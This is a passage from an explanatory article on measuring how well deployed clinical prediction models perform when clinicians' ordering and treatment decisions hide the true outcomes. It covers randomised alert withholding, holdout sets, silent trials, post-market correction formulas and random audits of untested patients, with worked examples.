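Clinicians will sometimes order the test despite the alert. Corbin and colleagues reject using those results, even with each weighted by the inverse of the override rate, because the decision to override probably depends on the patient, and partly on things that nobody records. If clinicians accept 80% of alerts, for example, that weight would be 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

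In the example, clinicians see alerts for 360 of the 400 orders with a predicted risk of 5%. If all 360 tests were done, 18 would be abnormal. Suppose clinicians override 72 of the alerts, often because the patient looks unwell, and 12 of those tests are abnormal. If each of the 72 tests is given a weight of 5 to represent all 360 orders, the 12 abnormal results count as 60, or 17% instead of 5%. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model underestimates risk.

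Corbin and colleagues treat the label as missing when an alert is overridden, even though the result is in the record, so whether a result counts depends only on the score and the random draw.

The discarded results can still help estimate the confounding function δ. When alerts were withheld, 5% of such orders had an abnormal result, so the evaluator expects 18 among the 360. Clinicians found 12 of these in the 72 tests they ran by overriding the alert (17%), which leaves 6 among the 288 tests they cancelled (2%). This makes δ about 2% − 17% = −15 percentage points. With enough withheld alerts, a hospital can estimate δ from data instead of assuming a value for it in a sensitivity analysis.

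### Orders that nobody placed

Randomly withholding alerts can be used to estimate the model's performance among the orders that clinicians place. In the first example, clinicians ordered a blood culture for 250 of 1,000 feverish patients. Randomising alerts at the moment of ordering would provide no information about the other 750, because without an order there was no alert to show or withhold.

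The method also assumes that alerts do not change what clinicians order later. If clinicians learn from the alerts and stop placing half of the orders with predictable results, the true AUROC among the remaining orders falls from 0.93 to 0.90, although the model hasn't changed. The weighted estimate would be correct for those orders, but the model would appear to have got worse. An alert for one order may also affect the next order for the same patient. Randomising by patient or admission reduces this problem, but clinicians can still apply what they learn from one patient's alerts to another patient.

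Finally, the hospital has to complete the tests it randomly selects for patients without an alert. If a blood sample clots or the patient goes home before the test, the result is missing for a reason other than random selection. The evaluator then needs an assumption about those patients, though usually about far fewer patients than without the sampled tests.

### Withholding alerts in practice

The deployment by Corbin and colleagues was simulated, but hospitals have since run randomised alerts. *SmartAlert* (Liang, 2025) reports a Stanford pilot of alerts that discourage repeat blood counts when the results are predictable. The pilot covered 9,270 admissions to eight units in two hospitals. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes a UCLA trial of a simpler alert, which discourages clinicians from repeating an HbA1c test within 30 days. When a clinician began such an order,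 software silently enrolled the patient and showed the alert for a random half of patients. Both trials were designed to measure how the alerts affect ordering. The same design would also give an evaluator labels, because patients without an alert are tested as usual.

Withholding an alert of this kind does the patient little harm, perhaps an avoidable blood draw, but withholding a sepsis warning could do far more. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) studies how hospitals can balance such harm against the need for data to retrain a model after deployment. The hospital withholds the score from a group of patients, called a holdout set. If the set is too small, the retrained model will be inaccurate for everyone, but a set that is too large leaves too many patients without the benefit of a score. The paper also stresses that the hospital has to create this group on purpose.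 Patients who had a score but no treatment are not a substitute, much as overridden alerts are no substitute for withheld ones.

Hospitals might do this without asking each patient. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that any such scheme must put patients' health and well-being first, and that each one needs its own ethical discussion. It also points out that a hospital without a holdout set must still choose between leaving the model as it is and retraining it on outcomes that the model has already altered.

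### Running a model silently

Before showing a model's predictions to anyone, a hospital can run the model silently, so that it scores patients in real time but nobody sees the scores. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes Stanford's software for this and reports a trial of twelve models, each predicting whether one component of a common blood test will be abnormal. The researchers trained the models on orders from 2015 to 2021. From 11 January to 15 February 2023, each model made a prediction whenever a clinician signed an order for its test.

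All twelve models had a lower AUROC in the silent trial than in the retrospective data, by about five percentage points on average. The table shows six of the models.

| Result predicted | Abnormal, retrospective | Abnormal, silent trial | AUROC, retrospective | AUROC, silent trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin | 50% | 47% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| White cell count | 29% | 27% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Calcium | 11% | 11% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
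| Carbon dioxide | 16% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Potassium | 6% | 8% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Sodium | 12% | 17% | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger drops. For sodium, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.75 to 0.82 and 0.70 to 0.72. The researchers suggest three causes but did not measure how much each contributed:

- Patients or practice may have changed since the training data. For example, the mean age of patients with a magnesium order rose from 53 to 62.
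- Some inputs that appear in the research database may not have reached the live record by the time of the order.
- The software that translates live data into the model's inputs may have matched some items wrongly.

Silent running can also reveal flaws in the design of a retrospective study, such as excluding patients for reasons nobody could have known at the time of prediction. An evaluation on old records can easily miss these flaws, however carefully the evaluator weights the patients.

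A silent trial does not remove selective ordering. The Stanford models made a prediction only when a clinician had signed an order, which suits a model that will advise against orders. The software can also score every patient on a ward at fixed intervals, but the hospital would still have no labels for untested patients.

This matters more when a model is meant to help clinicians decide whether to order a test at all. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, used the same software for a genetic test that looks for mutations linked to blood cancers. The AUROC showed no sign of a drop, at 0.76 in retrospective data and 0.77 in the silent trial (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.87). But a haematologist had already ordered the test for every patient in the trial, and about half of the results were positive.

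One of the model's strongest predictors was a prescription for allopurinol, a drug doctors often give during treatment for leukaemia and lymphoma. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model was sometimes "looking over the clinician's shoulders". Such a prescription would be missing for patients whom no specialist had yet assessed, and the trial cannot show how the model would perform for them.

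Readers may have to look closely to find out which patients a silent trial covered. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and oversee AI, cites earlier work that found that silent trials varied widely in terminology and reporting and had no formal guidance.

### Monitoring alerts without randomisation

Clinicians who see a model's predictions may prevent the outcomes it predicts. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that the evaluator then has to define the model's performance in causal terms. That definition determines whether ordinary records are enough to measure it or the hospital has to intervene, and which assumptions each option requires.

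Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a method that uses ordinary records. They object to randomly withholding alerts because, once clinicians rely on a model, patients without its alerts may be worse off. In a simulation based on a published model with an AUROC of 0.86, they gave flagged patients treatments that could prevent the outcome. As the treatments became more frequent and more effective, the observed AUROC fell as low as 0.24, although the predictions did not change.

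Their target is how well the alerts would predict outcomes if the model had never been deployed. Let D be the adverse outcome, A an alert, and P(I_pre) and P(I_post) the shares of patients who received the treatment before and after deployment. The method has two steps:

1. Estimate the average effect of treatment on the risk of D among the patients treated in each period, CE_pre and CE_post. The effect of deploying the model on the overall risk is then CE(M) = CE_post × P(I_post) − CE_pre × P(I_pre).
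2. Correct the observed figure. The PPV without the model's influence is P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A).

The example cohort illustrates this if Y now stands for an adverse outcome. Under pre-deployment care, 100 of the 200 flagged patients and 40 of the 800 unflagged ones would have the outcome. After deployment, the share of patients treated rises from 5% to 15%, all the extra treatment goes to flagged patients, and treatment lowers the risk by 40 percentage points. This prevents 40 outcomes, so 60 flagged patients have the outcome and the observed PPV is 30%. CE(M) is −0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = −0.04. The corrected PPV is 0.30 + 0.04/0.20 = 50%, the true value. A similar correction raises sensitivity from 60% to its true value of 71.4%. The negative predictive value needs no correction, because the method assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts.

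The weak point is the effect of treatment, which the evaluator has to estimate from patients whom doctors chose to treat. If unmeasured confounding biases that estimate by the same amount, b, before and after deployment, the size of the error in the PPV is

|b| × |P(I_post) − P(I_pre)| / P(A).

Suppose doctors treat patients who look sicker, so that the estimated benefit is 30 percentage points instead of 40. The error is then 0.10 × 0.10/0.20 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and the evaluator reports a PPV of 45%.

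The bias nearly cancels if the model cannot change how many patients receive the treatment. Ansari and colleagues give the example of transfer to an intensive care unit that is usually full. A model may change who gets a bed, but the number of transfers stays about the same, so P(I_post) − P(I_pre) is close to zero.

This result depends on b staying the same, which it may not, because an alert gives doctors a new reason to choose one patient over another. If 5% of patients are transferred in both periods but b falls from 10 percentage points to 2, because doctors now follow the alerts more than their own impressions, the PPV is off by 0.05 × 0.08/0.20, or 2 percentage points. The error is small here because few patients are transferred.

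The corrected figures closely matched the true ones in the researchers' simulations of a million patients. However, the simulated clinicians did not use information that only they could see, so the simulations do not test the method under this kind of unmeasured confounding. The method handles only binary outcomes and a single prediction per patient. It corrects labels that treatment has changed, but cannot supply a result for a patient who was never tested.

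### Testing a random sample of the untested

To learn about patients for whom nobody ordered a test, a hospital has to obtain the true label for some of them. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* suggests obtaining true labels for a smaller group when obtaining them for everyone would cost too much. Mansouri shows that if the hospital chooses that group at random, with known probabilities, the results identify μ0(x) for every kind of patient who had a chance of selection.

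The random audit in the earlier example sampled 100 of the 720 untested, unflagged patients and found 5 cases, a rate of 5% with a confidence interval of 1.6% to 11.3%. With 100 cases in the flagged group as before, this puts the model's sensitivity between 54% and 87%. This range is wider than the one for Γ = 2, but it allows for sampling error and requires no judgement about how sick the untested patients were. It also narrows with more data. If a hospital ten times as large tested 1,000 such patients and found 50 cases, the sensitivity would lie between about 66% and 76%.

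If some selected patients refuse the test, part of the original problem returns. Suppose 30 of the 100 selected patients decline, and the other 70 include 3 cases. Between 3% and 33% of the 100 then have the disease, and sensitivity could be from 29% to 80%, even before allowing for sampling error. The evaluator can narrow the sensitivity range to 70% to 77% by applying a limit of Γ = 2 to the patients who declined. Without the audit, the same limit would have to cover all 720 patients and would give a range of 58% to 82%.

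Many tests are also too dangerous to give at random. Few ethics committees would allow coronary angiograms in people with no sign of heart disease, but an extra blood test is much easier to justify. If doctors may veto the test for some patients, the audit does not measure how well the model performs for those patients. A safer test can replace a dangerous one, but its errors then become errors in the labels. The test also has to be done close to the time of the prediction, because a blood culture taken a week later does not show whether the patient was infected when the model made its prediction. The hospital therefore has to plan the sample before it collects the data.

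Linking records avoids these difficulties when the outcome is already in another record. In Mansouri's example, a hospital evaluating a model of adverse events within 30 days doesn't know what happened to patients who later went elsewhere for care, and other institutions' records can supply the missing outcomes. Linkage requires no invasive test, but the hospital still needs consent or legal authority to use the data, and some patients may have no matching record. Linkage also can't provide the result of a test that was never done.

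### Choosing which labels to recover

When each label costs money or effort, some are worth more than others. Mansouri derives a rule for spending a limited budget to narrow the bounds on a model's average loss in its worst cases. For a given model and a fixed cut-off for the worst cases, the evaluator ranks the patients without a label by

(range of disease probabilities that Γ allows) × (change in excess loss if the patient is ill instead of healthy) / (cost of the label),

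where excess loss is the part of the loss above the cut-off. The evaluator then recovers labels from the top of the list until the budget runs out.

The second factor can matter more than the first. Take the earlier model that predicts 50% for flagged patients and 5% for unflagged ones, with Γ = 2 and a cut-off of zero, so that the whole squared error counts. The disease probability of an untested flagged patient could range from 33% to 67%, but the squared error is 0.25 whether she is ill or healthy, so her label has no value for this purpose. For an untested unflagged patient, the range is only 2.6% to 9.5%, but the squared error is 0.90 higher if she is ill. Her label has a value of 0.069 × 0.90 = 0.062, so the evaluator should start with untested unflagged patients.

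Mansouri tested the rule on loans with known repayment outcomes, hiding about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways. With Γ = 3 and equal costs, using the rule to choose about 16% of the hidden outcomes to recover narrowed the gap between the bounds at the fixed cut-off by a median of 61%. Recovering the same number at random narrowed it by 16%, and choosing the loans least likely to have a known outcome narrowed it by 9%. Choosing the loans with the most uncertain predictions did not narrow it, because a prediction near 50% has about the same squared error whether or not the loan is repaid.

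When Mansouri retrained the model after each batch of recovered labels, the median width of the bounds fell from 0.097 to 0.035 with the rule and to 0.067 with random recovery. On loans set aside for checking, the models trained with the rule had a slightly lower loss in the worst cases (0.854 against 0.868) but a slightly higher average squared error (0.136 against 0.135).

A computer had hidden the outcomes of these loans, so recovering a label involved no refusals or harm. Mansouri also warns that targeted collection may burden some groups more than others.

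The comparison understates what a random sample can offer. After each audit, Mansouri kept the original Γ limits for every outcome still hidden, even when the sample was random. But a random sample of 16% of the hidden outcomes, about 4,700 loans, would give the default rate among the hidden loans to within one or two percentage points, without any limit on Γ. A hospital could combine the two approaches by giving patients with valuable labels a higher chance of selection and everyone else a small one. If it records those chances and none is zero, the evaluator can weight each patient's result by the inverse of their chance of selection.
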